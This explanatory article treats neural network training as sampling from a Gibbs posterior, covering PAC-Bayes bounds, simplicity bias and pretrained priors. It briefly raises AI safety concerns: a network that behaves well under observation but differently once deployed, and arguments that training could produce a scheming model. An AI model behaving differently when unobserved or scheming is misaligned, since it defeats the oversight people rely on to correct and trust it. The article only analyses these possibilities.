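# Neural network training as sampling from a Gibbs posterior, compared with gradient-based optimisation

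## What does it mean to say that training draws a network from a Gibbs posterior?

One mathematical model of neural network training treats the trained network as a random draw from a probability distribution called a Gibbs posterior. This distribution weights each possible network's prior probability by a factor that shrinks exponentially as the network's error on the training data grows. A number called the inverse temperature sets how fast the factor shrinks. Both terms come from statistical physics, where high-energy states of a gas are exponentially less likely than low-energy ones, and the temperature determines how much less likely. In the training model, error takes the place of energy.

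Researchers use the model to study why networks predict well on data outside their training set. People who worry about the motives of future AI systems reason in a similar way. For example, *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, combines the selection pressure that training applies to behaviour with a prior over what might drive that behaviour. However, developers train networks by gradient descent, a different procedure, and how closely its results match samples from the Gibbs posterior is an open question.

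### Weights, loss and gradient descent

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes an input, such as the pixels of an image, and computes an output, such as a probability for each possible label. Changing the weights changes the function. Even a small network has many weights. Maurer, Mirzaei and Pontil (2025) trained one with 400,000 weights on only 2,000 images of handwritten digits in *Generalization of Gibbs and Langevin Monte Carlo Algorithms in the Interpolation Regime*.

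The loss measures how wrong the network is on an example. *Statistical physics, Bayesian inference and neural information processing*, summer-school lecture notes by Grant, Nestler and colleagues (2022), uses half the squared difference between the network's output and the right answer. For classification, the loss is usually log loss, minus the logarithm of the probability the network gave to the correct label. The training loss, L, is the average loss over all n training examples.

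Gradient descent starts from random weights. At each step, it calculates how L would change if each weight moved slightly, then moves every weight a small amount in the direction that lowers L. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates these changes from a small random batch of examples, which saves much computation and adds randomness to the path the weights take.

In reinforcement learning there are no correct labels. The network chooses actions and receives rewards, and its policy is the rule that gives each action a probability in each situation. "Policy" can also mean any network's complete input-output behaviour, including a classifier's. A network's policy class is the set of all the behaviours that training can give it. Regret, which is used in place of loss, is the best expected reward that any policy in the class can achieve, minus the expected reward of the policy in question.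 In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) train a simulated mouse to find cheese on a grid. Reaching the cheese after T steps earns γ^(T−1), where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1, so a shorter path earns more when γ is below 1.

### From prior to posterior

A prior assigns a probability to each setting of the weights before any data come in. For a neural network, the obvious choice is the distribution from which the starting weights are drawn. Grant and colleagues want the prior to be as unrestricted as possible, while *Information-theoretic analysis of generalization capability of learning algorithms* (2017) treats it as a way to express a preference among hypotheses. A neural network's prior can do both. A broad distribution over weights may still heavily favour some policies, because far more weight settings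 compute those policies than compute others. This is one source of inductive bias, the tendency of a learning procedure to prefer one solution over another that fits the data equally well.

The posterior is the distribution after the data have come in. In its crudest form it is a filter. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, describe it as the result of drawing weights at random and keeping only the settings that get every training example right. Grant and colleagues soften the filter: a network that errs on an example survives with probability exp(−β × error), so a small mistake costs little and a large one costs a lot. After n examples the survival probabilities multiply, the errors add up in the exponent to nL, and the result is the Gibbs posterior:

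p(w | data) = φ(w) · exp(−nβL(w)) / Z

Here w is a setting of the weights, φ(w) is its prior probability, L(w) is its average training loss, and Z is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. The inverse temperature β sets how strongly the loss counts relative to the prior, and the temperature is 1/β. With log loss and β = 1, the exponential is the probability that the network gave to all n correct labels together, and the formula is ordinary Bayesian inference. Other values of β, and losses that can't be interpreted as probabilities, need a separate justification, which comes from a trade-off between average loss and distance from the prior. Elliott and colleagues replace L with an estimate of regret. Maurer and colleagues fold n into β, so their β equals nβ here.

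### Three policies at different temperatures

Suppose the mouse's policy class holds just three policies. Policy A moves up or left at random, wherever the cheese is. Policy B heads for the top-left corner and takes in the cheese if it lies on the way. Policy C walks straight to the cheese. Elliott and colleagues saw a network pass through stages much like these, but the numbers that follow are invented. Let the priors be 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, and the losses 0.5, 0.2 and 0. The posterior shares then depend only on nβ:

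| nβ | A | B | C | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 9% | 1% | 0.468 |
| 5 | 63.2% | 28.3% | 8.5% | 0.372 |
| 10 | 21.5% | 43.1% | 35.4% | 0.194 |
| 30 | under 0.01% | 2.2% | 97.8% | 0.004 |

Multiplying 0.90 by exp(−2.5), 0.09 by exp(−1) and 0.01 by exp(0) gives 0.074, 0.033 and 0.010. Dividing each of these by their sum gives the second row.

B is the most probable policy only when nβ is between about 7.7 and 11. It has a tenth of A's prior and a loss 0.3 lower, so the two are equally probable when exp(0.3nβ) equals 10, at nβ of about 7.7. C has a ninth of B's prior and a loss 0.2 lower, so it becomes more probable than B once exp(0.2nβ) exceeds 9, at nβ of about 11. In general, a policy with a lower loss but a smaller prior becomes as probable as its rival when nβ equals the logarithm of the ratio of the rival's prior to its own, divided by the gap in loss. Because of the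 logarithm, a policy with a millionth of its rival's prior needs only six times the nβ of a policy with a tenth, if the gap in loss is the same. Halving the gap doubles the nβ required.

The last column falls from top to bottom, as it must. Maurer and colleagues prove that the posterior's average training loss never rises as β grows, because its rate of decline equals the variance of the loss across the posterior, and a variance cannot be negative. The result covers only training loss, and loss on new data can rise or fall as β grows.

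At infinite temperature β is zero, so the exponential equals one for every policy and only the prior counts. As the temperature falls towards zero, the share of every policy that fits worse than the best one also falls towards zero. *Information-theoretic Characterizations of Generalization Error for the Gibbs Algorithm* (2022) describes this limit as ordinary loss minimisation with a negligible prior. That is right when policies have different losses, but the prior still determines how policies with equal losses divide their share. Suppose C is really two policies that act identically in every training episode and differently elsewhere, with priors of 0.008 and 0.002. They divide C's share four to one at every temperature, so at zero temperature they hold 80 and 20 per cent of the total.

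Ties between weight settings are normal in large networks. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, cites a result that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights, where d is the number of input dimensions, can fit any labels on n data points. Many weight settings therefore fit the data perfectly but give different outputs on other inputs. Levine's safety concern is that, because of this, a network that behaved well under observation may behave differently once deployed.

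When the weights vary continuously, as they do in real networks, the perfect fits usually form curves or surfaces. These have no volume and therefore zero prior probability, so the zero-temperature limit can't be found simply by rescaling the prior over them. Hwang's *Laplace's Method Revisited* (1980) shows that, under smoothness conditions, the limit is concentrated on the highest-dimensional surfaces of minima. The probability near a solution depends on both the prior density there and the volume of nearby weights that fit almost as well.

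### A random draw and the most probable network

At nβ = 10, B is the most probable policy, but a random draw gives a different policy 57 per cent of the time. If the ideal described training exactly, a hundred separate training runs would yield about 43 networks that follow B, 35 that follow C and 21 or 22 that follow A. Statisticians call the most probable setting the maximum a posteriori, or MAP, estimate. It is much easier to work with than the whole distribution, and *Basics of Bayesian learning*, an introductory post on LessWrong, explains when it is a good substitute. With plenty of data and a unique best setting, the posterior concentrates on that setting and the two agree. With more weights than the data can determine, the posterior stays spread over the perfect fits even when the assumed noise goes to zero, so the MAP estimate leaves out most of the distribution.

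One can also average the outputs of many networks drawn from the posterior, rather than use a single draw. *The surrogate Gibbs-posterior of a corrected stochastic MALA* (2023) considers both the single draw and this average as estimators. A developer who trains and releases one model is doing something closer to using a single draw.

### Weights, policies and outputs

Papers in this literature use similar names, and often the same symbols, for three different distributions. The formula above gives a distribution over weights. Each setting of the weights computes one policy, and Mingard and colleagues call this correspondence the parameter-function map. Adding up the probabilities of all the settings that compute the same policy gives a distribution over policies.

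The most probable weights may not compute the most probable policy. Suppose the mouse's network has 1,000 possible weight settings, all equally likely beforehand, of which 900 compute A, 90 compute B and 10 compute C, matching the priors in the example. At nβ = 10, each setting for C has a posterior probability of 3.5 per cent and each setting for B only about 0.5 per cent, so the most probable weights compute C. The most probable policy is still B, because B has nine times as many settings as C. With equal priors on the weights, the most probable setting computes C at every finite temperature.

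Baldock and Marzari (2019), in *Bayesian Neural Networks at Finite Temperature*, show that with a Gaussian prior of standard deviation σ on the weights, the most probable weights are those that minimise the total log loss plus the sum of squared weights divided by 2σ². Developers routinely minimise something of this form in ordinary training. If the minimisation succeeded completely, it would find the most probable weights, which need not compute the most probable policy.

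Each policy also has its own distribution over outputs, separate from the posterior over policies. Policy A goes up half the time and left half the time, whatever its posterior probability. A comment under the Alignment Forum post *RL with KL penalties is better seen as Bayesian inference* describes a policy as equivalent to a collection of distributions over actions, one for each state. In *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026), the temperature parameter β controls how strongly one policy concentrates on high-reward outputs. It is different from the β of the Gibbs posterior, which affects which network is likely to result from training.

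### What the ideal leaves out

Grant and colleagues note that the Gibbs distribution arises "without invoking specific algorithms", which explains most of the differences between it and real training. The formula compares all weight settings at once, with no starting point, route or limit on computing time. A gradient method has to start somewhere and uses only the slope at its current weights, and its first few thousand steps may settle which region of weights the rest of the run explores. To define the probability that an optimiser finds a given function, Mingard and colleagues have to average over random starting weights, stop each run after the first pass through the data that ends with no errors, and discard the runs that never get there, and none of these choices appears in the posterior.

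In the mouse example, the exact posterior gives C a share of 98 per cent at nβ = 30. But if a network starts at A and descends to B, and every small change from B raises the loss, plain gradient descent stays at B. A run that runs out of compute may not even get that far. The random batches of SGD add noise that might move the network on from B, but whether that noise acts like a temperature is a separate question. Drawing from the exact posterior instead is impractical because Bayesian inference is NP-hard in general, as *Basics of Bayesian learning* points out.

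The ideal is still tempting as a default assumption when little is known about the optimiser. A commenter on *Why neural networks generalise*, another Alignment Forum post, argues that someone who knows only that the optimiser starts at random and ends at an optimum might as well assume that the endpoint follows the starting distribution, conditioned on being optimal, but calls this a "kind-of-silly" way to model the process. Elliott and colleagues build their theory on the posterior and then test its predictions on SGD, and they describe the precise relationship between the posterior and SGD as an open challenge.

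## Where does the formula come from, and what does it guarantee?

The Gibbs posterior solves an optimisation problem: find the distribution over weights that makes the average training loss low without straying too far from the prior. Distance here means the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a distribution q and a prior φ, it is

KL(q‖φ) = E_q[log(q(w)/φ(w))]

where E_q is the average over weights drawn from q. The divergence is zero when q and φ are the same and positive otherwise. In the mouse example, moving all the probability to policy C, which has a prior of 0.01, gives a divergence of log 100, or 4.6. Moving it all to A, with a prior of 0.90, gives only 0.1. If q puts positive probability on a point whose prior probability is zero, the divergence is infinite, which matters for networks trained by SGD.

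### Trading loss against distance from the prior

The quantity to minimise is

F(q) = E_q[L] + KL(q‖φ)/(nβ)

Without the second term, the best q would put all its probability on the weights with the lowest training loss. A larger nβ reduces the penalty for moving q away from the prior.

To find the minimum, take the logarithm of the Gibbs formula, p(w) = φ(w) exp(−nβL(w))/Z, and solve for the loss:

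L(w) = [log φ(w) − log p(w) − log Z]/(nβ)

Substituting this into F(q) makes the log φ terms cancel and leaves

F(q) = KL(q‖p)/(nβ) − log Z/(nβ)

The last term does not depend on q, and the first is zero only when q equals p. The Gibbs posterior is therefore the unique minimiser. *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds* (Alquier, 2021) credits the general form of this result to Donsker and Varadhan.

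At nβ = 10, the mouse example gives these values:

| Distribution q | Average loss | KL/(nβ) | F(q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The prior | 0.468 | 0 | 0.468 |
| All on B | 0.200 | 0.241 | 0.441 |
| All on C | 0 | 0.461 | 0.461 |
| Gibbs posterior | 0.194 | 0.163 | 0.357 |

KL-penalised reinforcement learning makes the same trade-off over a policy's outputs, with reward in place of loss. The derivation doesn't show why the penalty should be KL divergence rather than another measure. Physicists, statisticians and learning theorists reached the formula in different ways, and they disagree about what it means.

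### Loss as energy

In *A Statistical Approach to Learning and Generalization in Layered Neural Networks* (1990), Levin, Tishby and Solla required that minimising a network's error be equivalent to maximising the likelihood of the data. Because errors add across examples while probabilities multiply, the probability of an example must be proportional to exp(−β × error). Bayes' rule then gives the Gibbs posterior.

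Grant and colleagues extend the analogy with physics by treating the negative KL divergence from the prior as entropy. The free energy, which is energy minus temperature times entropy, then equals n times F(q). A physical system held at a fixed temperature settles where its free energy is lowest.

Whether training a network actually samples from a Gibbs distribution is a separate question. Seung, Sompolinsky and Tishby (1992), in *Statistical mechanics of learning from examples*, assume that training is random in a way that leads to one. Their earlier *Learning Curves in Large Neural Networks* restricts its analysis to algorithms for which this is true. Some early numerical support came from Bilbro and Van den Bout (1992), who derived the theory of Levin, Tishby and Solla without statistical mechanics in *Maximum Entropy and Learning Theory* and tested it on a small network that learned a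 one-dimensional probability density from samples. They found the theory useful for predicting average training behaviour, but results from such a small network are weak evidence about modern ones.

### A belief or a decision?

Statisticians came to the formula while looking for a way to update beliefs without a full model of the data. Bissiri, Holmes and Walker (2013), in *A General Framework for Updating Belief Distributions*, give the example of someone who wants to learn a population's median without knowing the shape of its distribution. The distance between a guess and each observation can serve as a loss function that connects the median to the data. They require that updating on one observation and then on another give the same result as updating on both at once. They prove that the penalty for moving away from the prior must then be KL divergence, which makes the new belief proportional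 to the prior times exp(−loss). This is Bayes' rule when the loss is log loss. They consider the result an equally valid belief for other losses, although the scale of the loss then needs separate calibration.

McAlinn and Takanashi (2026) disagree. In *When Is Generalized Bayes Bayesian?*, they prove that the Gibbs posterior is a Bayesian belief only if the loss is the negative logarithm of a likelihood, up to scale and a term that depends on the data alone. They test this by adding up exp(−β × loss) over every possible outcome. A proper probability model exists only if the total is the same for every setting of the weights, in which case dividing by the total gives that model.

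Squared error passes this test when outputs can be any real number, because it corresponds to Gaussian noise of a fixed size. Log loss passes at β = 1, because a network's label probabilities sum to one. It generally fails at β = 2, because the sum of the squared probabilities depends on the network's prediction. The sum is 0.5 for label probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5, but 0.82 for 0.9 and 0.1. "Cold" posteriors, which use log loss with β above 1, are therefore not, in general, Bayesian beliefs.

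When the test fails, McAlinn and Takanashi interpret the distribution as a decision rule, a randomised choice that balances loss against departure from a default. They also arrive at KL divergence, by requiring that unrelated subproblems have unrelated solutions. But probability theory then doesn't determine β, so the user has to choose it. Z also stops being evidence for or against a model, since adding to the loss a constant that depends only on the data changes Z but not the posterior.

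Anyone using the Gibbs posterior to predict which network a developer will get has to estimate β from real training runs, because the loss function doesn't determine it.

### A limit on the loss on new data

Let R(w) be the expected loss of a network on a new example. A network chosen because it fits the training data will usually have a training loss L below R. PAC-Bayes bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") limit the difference for whole distributions of networks. Catoni's version, as Alquier presents it, assumes that the loss lies between 0 and C, that the n examples are independent, and that φ and β are fixed in advance. Then, with probability at least 1 − ε over the choice of training set, every distribution q satisfies

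E_q[R] ≤ E_q[L] + βC²/8 + [KL(q‖φ) + log(1/ε)]/(nβ)

The terms that depend on q add up to F(q), so the Gibbs posterior gives the lowest bound.

The proof starts with a single network chosen before seeing the data. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of bounded quantities, limits how far that network's training loss is likely to fall below its true loss. Averaging over the prior extends this limit to a network drawn at random, still before seeing the data. The identity that produced the Gibbs posterior then converts this average into a bound that holds for every q at once, with a KL term that accounts for choosing q after seeing the data.

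Alquier considers an example with 100 classifiers, equal priors and 1,000 examples. The loss counts mistakes, so C = 1. The best classifier gets 26 per cent of the examples wrong, and putting all the probability on it gives a KL divergence of log 100. With ε = 0.05, the bound is tightest at a β of about 0.25, where the other two terms add 0.031 each. The Gibbs posterior's average error rate on new data is therefore below 32.2 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. In a related result, which holds in expectation over training sets and uses a slightly smaller β, that error is within 4.8 percentage points of the best classifier's true error.

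The same calculation gives no useful guarantee for even a modest neural network. Alquier's example has 100 hidden units, inputs of 10,000 pixels, and weights that can only be +1 or −1, which allows 2^1,000,100 settings. With 10,000 training examples, a uniform prior and no training errors, the formula gives an upper bound of about 5.9 on the error rate, which can't exceed 1 anyway. (Alquier prints 13.58, apparently an arithmetic slip.) A million examples would lower the bound to 0.59, still above the 0.5 error rate of guessing at random between two labels.

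Other bounds do better in particular cases. McAllester's bound has no β, and replaces the last two terms with the square root of a quantity roughly equal to KL(q‖φ)/(2n). If we rewrite the square root as a minimum over an added parameter, the best q for each value of that parameter is again a Gibbs posterior. Several later bounds shrink in proportion to 1/n instead of 1/√n when the training error is zero, which helps with neural networks because they often fit their training data perfectly.

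### The exact gap, and what raising β does to it

A bound may be far above the true value. For the Gibbs posterior an exact formula exists. In *Information-theoretic Characterizations of Generalization Error for the Gibbs Algorithm*, Aminian, Bu and colleagues prove that, averaged over training sets,

loss on new data − training loss = I_SKL(W; S)/(nβ)

I_SKL, the symmetrised KL information, measures how strongly the weights W depend on the training set S. It compares matched pairs, in which each training set is paired with weights drawn from its own posterior, with mismatched pairs, in which the weights are drawn from the posterior for a different training set. I_SKL is the sum of the KL divergences between the distributions of matched and mismatched pairs, taken in both directions.

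The proof starts from the logarithm of the Gibbs formula, log φ(w) − nβL(w) − log Z. Re-pairing doesn't change the average of log φ(w), which depends only on the weights, or the average of log Z, which depends only on the training set. Only the loss term changes. For mismatched weights, L(w) is the loss on data that wasn't used to train them, so the change is exactly nβ times the gap.

Since KL divergences are never negative, the average loss on new data is never below the average training loss. Raising β increases the denominator, but it usually increases the numerator too, because the weights depend more strongly on the training data. Aminian and colleagues show that the gap between the two losses is at most β/2 when the examples are independent and the loss is between 0 and 1. This bound is uninformative once β reaches 2, because a loss in that range already limits the gap to 1 for any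 β.

A wider generalisation gap can accompany better predictions. Aminian and colleagues calculate the gap for a learner that estimates a mean under squared error with a Gaussian prior. With 100 observations of variance 1 and a prior of variance 1 centred on the true mean, the gap is 0.01 at nβ = 0.5. As β grows, the gap rises towards 0.02, but the expected loss on new data falls from 1.50 towards 1.01 because a single draw from the posterior becomes less noisy.

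In another simple case, a linear network learning from noisy labels, Grant and colleagues find that raising β lowers log loss on new examples until β matches the noise in the labels, then increases it. In their example β also sets how much noise the predictions allow for, so too high a β makes the network overconfident.

### Do the guarantees cover networks trained by SGD?

The exact formula applies only to a learner that samples from the Gibbs posterior, because the proof depends on the posterior's exponential form. It may not hold if the sampled weights are adjusted afterwards.

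Catoni's bound covers every distribution q, but under a continuous prior it gives no useful guarantee for a single SGD run. The run produces one setting of the weights, which has zero probability under the prior, so the KL divergence is infinite. SGD's random starting weights and batches do produce a distribution over final weights, but computing its divergence from the prior would require its density in a space with one dimension per weight. Rounding the weights makes the divergence finite, but it can still be large, as in Alquier's example of a network with weights of +1 and −1.

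A learner that only approximates the Gibbs posterior can keep some of its guarantees. *On the properties of variational approximations of Gibbs posteriors* (2015) shows that a simpler distribution can replace the posterior without slowing convergence to the best possible prediction, if the KL divergence between the two is small enough. SGD comes with no comparable limit on this divergence. Bieringer and colleagues show in *The surrogate Gibbs-posterior of a corrected stochastic MALA* how much a small change to an algorithm can matter. They study a sampler that proposes a noisy gradient step and then accepts or rejects it by comparing losses. If the comparison uses a small batch instead of the full data, the sampler converges to a different distribution, whose accuracy depends on the batch size rather than the full sample size n. They had to add a correction term to this comparison to recover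 the benefit of the full data set, and SGD has no accept-or-reject step to which such a term could be added.

A good reply to this pessimism is to build a distribution around the solution that SGD finds and compute a bound for that distribution. Dziugaite and Roy did this in 2017, as Alquier describes. They used a Gaussian distribution over the weights, with a prior centred on the random starting weights, and ran SGD on the bound itself to adjust the Gaussian's centre and width. The method benefits from flat minima, regions where the weights can move some way without raising the loss. If a weight's centre does not move, narrowing its standard deviation to half the prior's adds about 0.3 to the KL divergence, while narrowing it to a hundredth of the prior's adds about 4.1. On MNIST, a standard set of images of handwritten digits, their bounds on the error rate were between 0.16 and 0.22, while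 the actual error was about 0.03.

Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues later reduced the bound on MNIST to 0.0279, with a test error of about 0.02. They used part of the training data to construct the prior and computed the bound on the rest. This is legitimate, but the KL term then measures only the distance from a prior already fitted to data. A small value is therefore weak evidence about whether the original distribution of starting weights favoured the final network.

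These certificates apply to a network with random noise added to its weights, not to the noise-free network that a developer would normally release. They also do not show that SGD samples well from the Gibbs posterior, because a Gaussian around one solution can have a low bound even if it misses most of the regions where the posterior probability lies.

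## Which networks are probable before any training?

The bound for Alquier's network with a million binary weights was useless because a uniform prior gives each setting of the weights a tiny probability. But many settings compute the same function. Swapping two hidden units along with their connections leaves the output unchanged, so if a function uses 100 different hidden units, at least 100! (about 10^158) settings compute it.

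Swapping units multiplies the number of weight settings by the same factor for nearly every function, so it leaves their relative probabilities unchanged. Other redundancies make some functions more probable than others. A ReLU unit, a very common type, outputs its input when that is positive and zero otherwise. If a unit never receives a positive input, its outgoing weights can take any value without changing the function, so a function that needs few working units can have far more settings than one that needs them all. *Renormalized Entropy from Symmetries* (2026) makes the related point that, when weights are continuous, functions that change slowly as the weights change are more probable.

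Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep Learning Generalizes Because the Parameter-Function Map Is Biased Towards Simple Functions*, estimated how unevenly the parameter-function map distributes prior probability over functions. They write P(f) for the total prior probability of the parameters that produce a function f. Functions that fit the data equally well have posterior probabilities proportional to P(f).

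### Ten billion random networks

Valle Pérez and colleagues measured P(f) on a network small enough for the same function to come up repeatedly. It had seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units each, and one binary output. The inputs have 128 possible combinations, so there are 2^128 (about 3 × 10^38) possible functions, and the network can compute almost all of them. They drew random weights ten billion times from one distribution and ten million times from several others, and counted how often each function appeared.

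The frequencies of functions across the ten billion draws closely followed Zipf's law, with the r-th most common function having a probability of about 1/(89r). The most common function appears about once in 89 draws. If all functions were equally likely, ten billion draws would almost certainly never produce the same one twice. Extended to all 2^128 functions, the law implies probabilities that span 39 orders of magnitude, but most of that range is extrapolation because ten billion draws can't measure probabilities much below one in ten billion.

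In a sample of 100 million draws, every high-probability function had low complexity. Valle Pérez and colleagues wrote each function as a string of its 128 outputs and measured the string's Lempel–Ziv complexity, which is based on how many distinct chunks a compression program needs to rebuild it. The highest probability at each complexity K fell roughly as 2^(−aK+b), where a and b are constants. With a = 1, ten extra bits of complexity lower this maximum about a thousandfold.

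For a larger convolutional network labelling 1,000 photographs, the probabilities had to be estimated with a Gaussian process, an approximation that is exact for infinitely wide networks. Simpler labellings were again more probable.

A prior like this helps when the target function is simple. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) explain in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* that a learner that guesses weights at random until it fits the data needs at most about 1/p guesses on average, where p is the prior probability of the target function. The learner behaves as if it were choosing among only 1/p functions, so the number of examples it needs grows with log(1/p), regardless of how many weights the network has.

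The same idea gives much better guarantees than a prior over weights did. Suppose a learner draws a function from P(f), conditional on getting all n training labels right. With probability at least 1 − ε over the choice of training set,

−ln(1 − error) ≤ [ln(1/P(S)) + ln(2n/ε)]/(n − 1)

where the error is the learner's expected error rate on new data and P(S) is the probability that a random network labels the whole training set S correctly. For a convolutional network that learned to separate the digits 0–4 from 5–9 on 10,000 images, Valle Pérez and colleagues calculated a bound of 13.4 per cent. The actual error was 2.3 per cent. Working backwards, P(S) must be about e^−1,400. That is tiny, but if every labelling were equally likely it would be e^−6,931, and the bound would be 50 per cent, no better than guessing. The 13.4 per cent applies to SGD only if SGD picks among perfect fits roughly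 as the prior does.

### Why should simple functions be common?

Dingle, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs*, give a general argument from algorithmic information theory. The Kolmogorov complexity K of an output is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints it. A universal computer given random bits as its program runs a particular K-bit program with probability 2^−K, so an output of complexity K has at least that probability. Levin proved that its probability can't be much higher.

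A neural network is not a universal computer, but half of the result carries over. Take any map from inputs to outputs, where in this case the inputs are weight settings and the outputs are functions. A short program can run the map on every input, tabulate how often each output appears, and give the frequent outputs short codewords. An output with probability P then needs a codeword of about log2(1/P) bits. Its complexity is therefore at most log2(1/P) plus a constant, which rearranges to

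P ≤ 2^(−K + constant)

So a probable output must have a short description. That description has to include the map, so the argument is informative only if the map itself takes few bits to specify. This is the first of five conditions that Dingle and colleagues impose, and neural networks seem to meet it, because the instruction "put these weights into this architecture and evaluate it on every input" is short. There must also be many outputs and many more inputs than outputs, and the map must be nonlinear. The fifth condition is that the map must not produce mainly pseudorandom outputs like the digits of π, which have short programs but which compression software cannot shorten much.

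One of their examples shows why the first condition matters. In a map built from a random 32 × 32 matrix, fewer than 0.1 per cent of the outputs accounted for over half of the inputs, but these outputs were no simpler than the rest. A matrix with a short description did produce a bias towards simplicity.

The theorem gives only an upper bound on a function's probability, so a simple function can still be very improbable, and the theorem doesn't prove that a given map is biased. Kolmogorov complexity is also uncomputable, and its value depends on the choice of universal computer, up to a constant that may not be negligible for small systems. *Exploring Simplicity Bias in 1D Dynamical Systems* states that it is still undetermined which systems will show the bias. For neural networks, then, the evidence comes mostly from the sampling experiments, and the theory makes their results less surprising.

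### Changing the prior by changing the starting weights

Even a strong bias towards simplicity may be too weak to make a random network likely to compute a simple function, because complex functions are so numerous. The number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K. If each has a probability of about 2^−K, the two factors cancel, and a random network is about as likely to have one level of complexity as another. If the probability falls only as 2^(−0.8K), functions of complexity 120 are together about a million times as probable as functions of complexity 20.

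Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, tested how this affects learning. They replaced ReLU with tanh, which maps any input to a value between −1 and 1. In a deep tanh network, the spread σ of the random starting weights controls how erratic the function is, so they could vary the prior without changing the architecture. For a tanh network with ten layers of 40 units and the same seven Boolean inputs, the prior at σ = 1 resembled that of a ReLU network, but at σ = 8 it favoured simple functions much less. Changing σ in a ReLU network made little difference to the prior.

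Mingard and colleagues then trained the σ = 1 and σ = 8 networks on 64 of the 128 input combinations until the networks made no errors on them, using a variant of SGD that revisits misclassified examples more often. About 2 × 10^19 functions fit 64 labels perfectly. On simple targets, the σ = 8 network predicted the remaining 64 labels significantly worse than the σ = 1 network, and it typically learned functions more complex than the target. They estimate that the σ = 8 prior still made the simplest functions about 10^25 times as probable as the average function, but this did not offset the number of complex ones. On very complex targets, both networks predicted badly. Larger starting weights also worsened predictions on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs.

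Changing σ also changes where SGD starts, so these results alone don't prove that the prior caused the worse performance. But the prior is the likelier explanation, because Mingard and colleagues could predict the complexity of the learned functions without modelling the path SGD takes. They did this by combining the prior with how well functions of each complexity fit the data.

It is less clear what variance to assume for the weights of an ordinary network. Valle Pérez and colleagues measured the variance of the weights after SGD and found it about ten times smaller than they had assumed. Their bounds rose above 50 per cent when they recalculated them with the measured value. They suggest that SGD may favour better solutions than random sampling would.

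### Is simplicity a general property of neural networks?

In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) argue that whether untrained networks are biased towards simple functions depends on their architecture. They drew random weights for many architectures with two inputs, evaluated each network on a grid of points, and treated the outputs as a greyscale image. ReLU networks produced smooth images at any depth and weight size. Networks with tanh, Gaussian or sine units produced more intricate images as depth and weight size grew. Layer normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network, removed the effect of weight size. Residual connections, which let signals bypass a layer, biased every architecture towards simple functions. Multiplying internal signals together, as attention layers do, had the opposite effect. Width made no difference.

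These choices also affected trained networks. On a task that involved adding whole numbers and checking the remainder after division, a ReLU network learned only the version with the smoothest pattern. On harder versions, it fitted the training data perfectly but failed on new inputs. Some networks with other units succeeded on those versions after the experimenters tuned the scale of the networks' signals.

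Whether a function counts as simple also depends on the measure. Teney and colleagues used three: the frequencies of the function's component waves, the order of its component polynomials, and how compressible its outputs are. The measures largely agreed, but different units produced distinctive patterns that none of them captured. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) notes that researchers often use such measures because they are practical to compute, and that other definitions are possible. A claim that one behaviour is simpler than another, and so more probable, therefore needs a measure that has been checked against the architecture in question.

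In a follow-up, *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) used an algorithm to find the unit shape that gave the best predictions on a given type of task. For image classification, the result was very close to units already in common use, with little gain in accuracy. For tabular data, such as records of electricity use, the new units favoured more complex functions and closed the gap between neural networks and decision trees. A single unit designed for 22 arithmetic-like tasks together reached an average accuracy of 61.5 per cent, compared with 19.9 per cent for ReLU.

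The same study included a case where simplicity led to the wrong rule. Each training image joined a handwritten digit to a photograph, and either half was enough to predict the label. ReLU networks relied entirely on the digit, so they did no better than chance when only the photograph was informative. Networks with different units relied more on the photograph.

The objection shows that a neural network's bias towards simplicity depends on its design, but random weights still give a very uneven distribution over functions. The 2024 study included an architecture with no bias towards any frequency, and it was practically useless for learning. Teney and colleagues also accept that the simplicity bias of standard networks works very well on average. They think it suits image data partly because researchers spent years keeping the designs that performed well on images. Transformers, the architecture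 behind language models, have a similar bias. An untrained GPT-2, an early language model, produces relatively simple, compressible sequences of text fragments.

### When training starts from a pretrained model

Developers rarely fine-tune a language model from random weights. They start from a model that has already learned to predict a large body of text, so the result of this pretraining takes over the role of the prior. In the ideal model the substitution is exact. If pretraining has loss L₁ on n₁ examples and fine-tuning has loss L₂ on n₂, the final distribution is proportional to

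φ(w) · exp(−n₁β₁L₁(w)) · exp(−n₂β₂L₂(w))

The first two factors make up the pretraining posterior, which is the prior for fine-tuning.

Pretraining can reverse which policy is more probable after fine-tuning. Suppose the cheese is always in the top-left corner during the mouse's fine-tuning, so that policy B (head for the corner) and policy C (head for the cheese) both score perfectly. Fine-tuning then can't change the ratio of their probabilities, however long it lasts. With the original priors of 0.09 for B and 0.01 for C, B ends up with 90 per cent of their combined probability. If the mouse is first pretrained on varied mazes, the same fine-tuning data leave B with 55 per cent after pretraining to nβ = 10, and about 2 per cent after pretraining to nβ = 30.

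Unlike a random draw of weights, a pretrained prior already contains evidence from the pretraining data and habits learned from them. A behaviour that would take an enormous number of bits to specify from scratch, such as answering in French, may need only a small adjustment to a model trained on a lot of French. Anyone who argues that training will produce a scheming model because scheming is simple has to specify whether they mean simple under the random prior or the pretrained one.

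In practice a developer has one pretrained model, not a distribution over models. A prior concentrated on that model would rule out every other setting of the weights, so a theorist has to spread it over nearby settings. Gan and Isola (2026) did this in *Neural Thickets* by adding small Gaussian noise to every weight of language models with between 0.5 and 32 billion weights. The larger the model, the more often random noise improved its score on a given task. The changes that helped most on one task tended to hurt performance on others.

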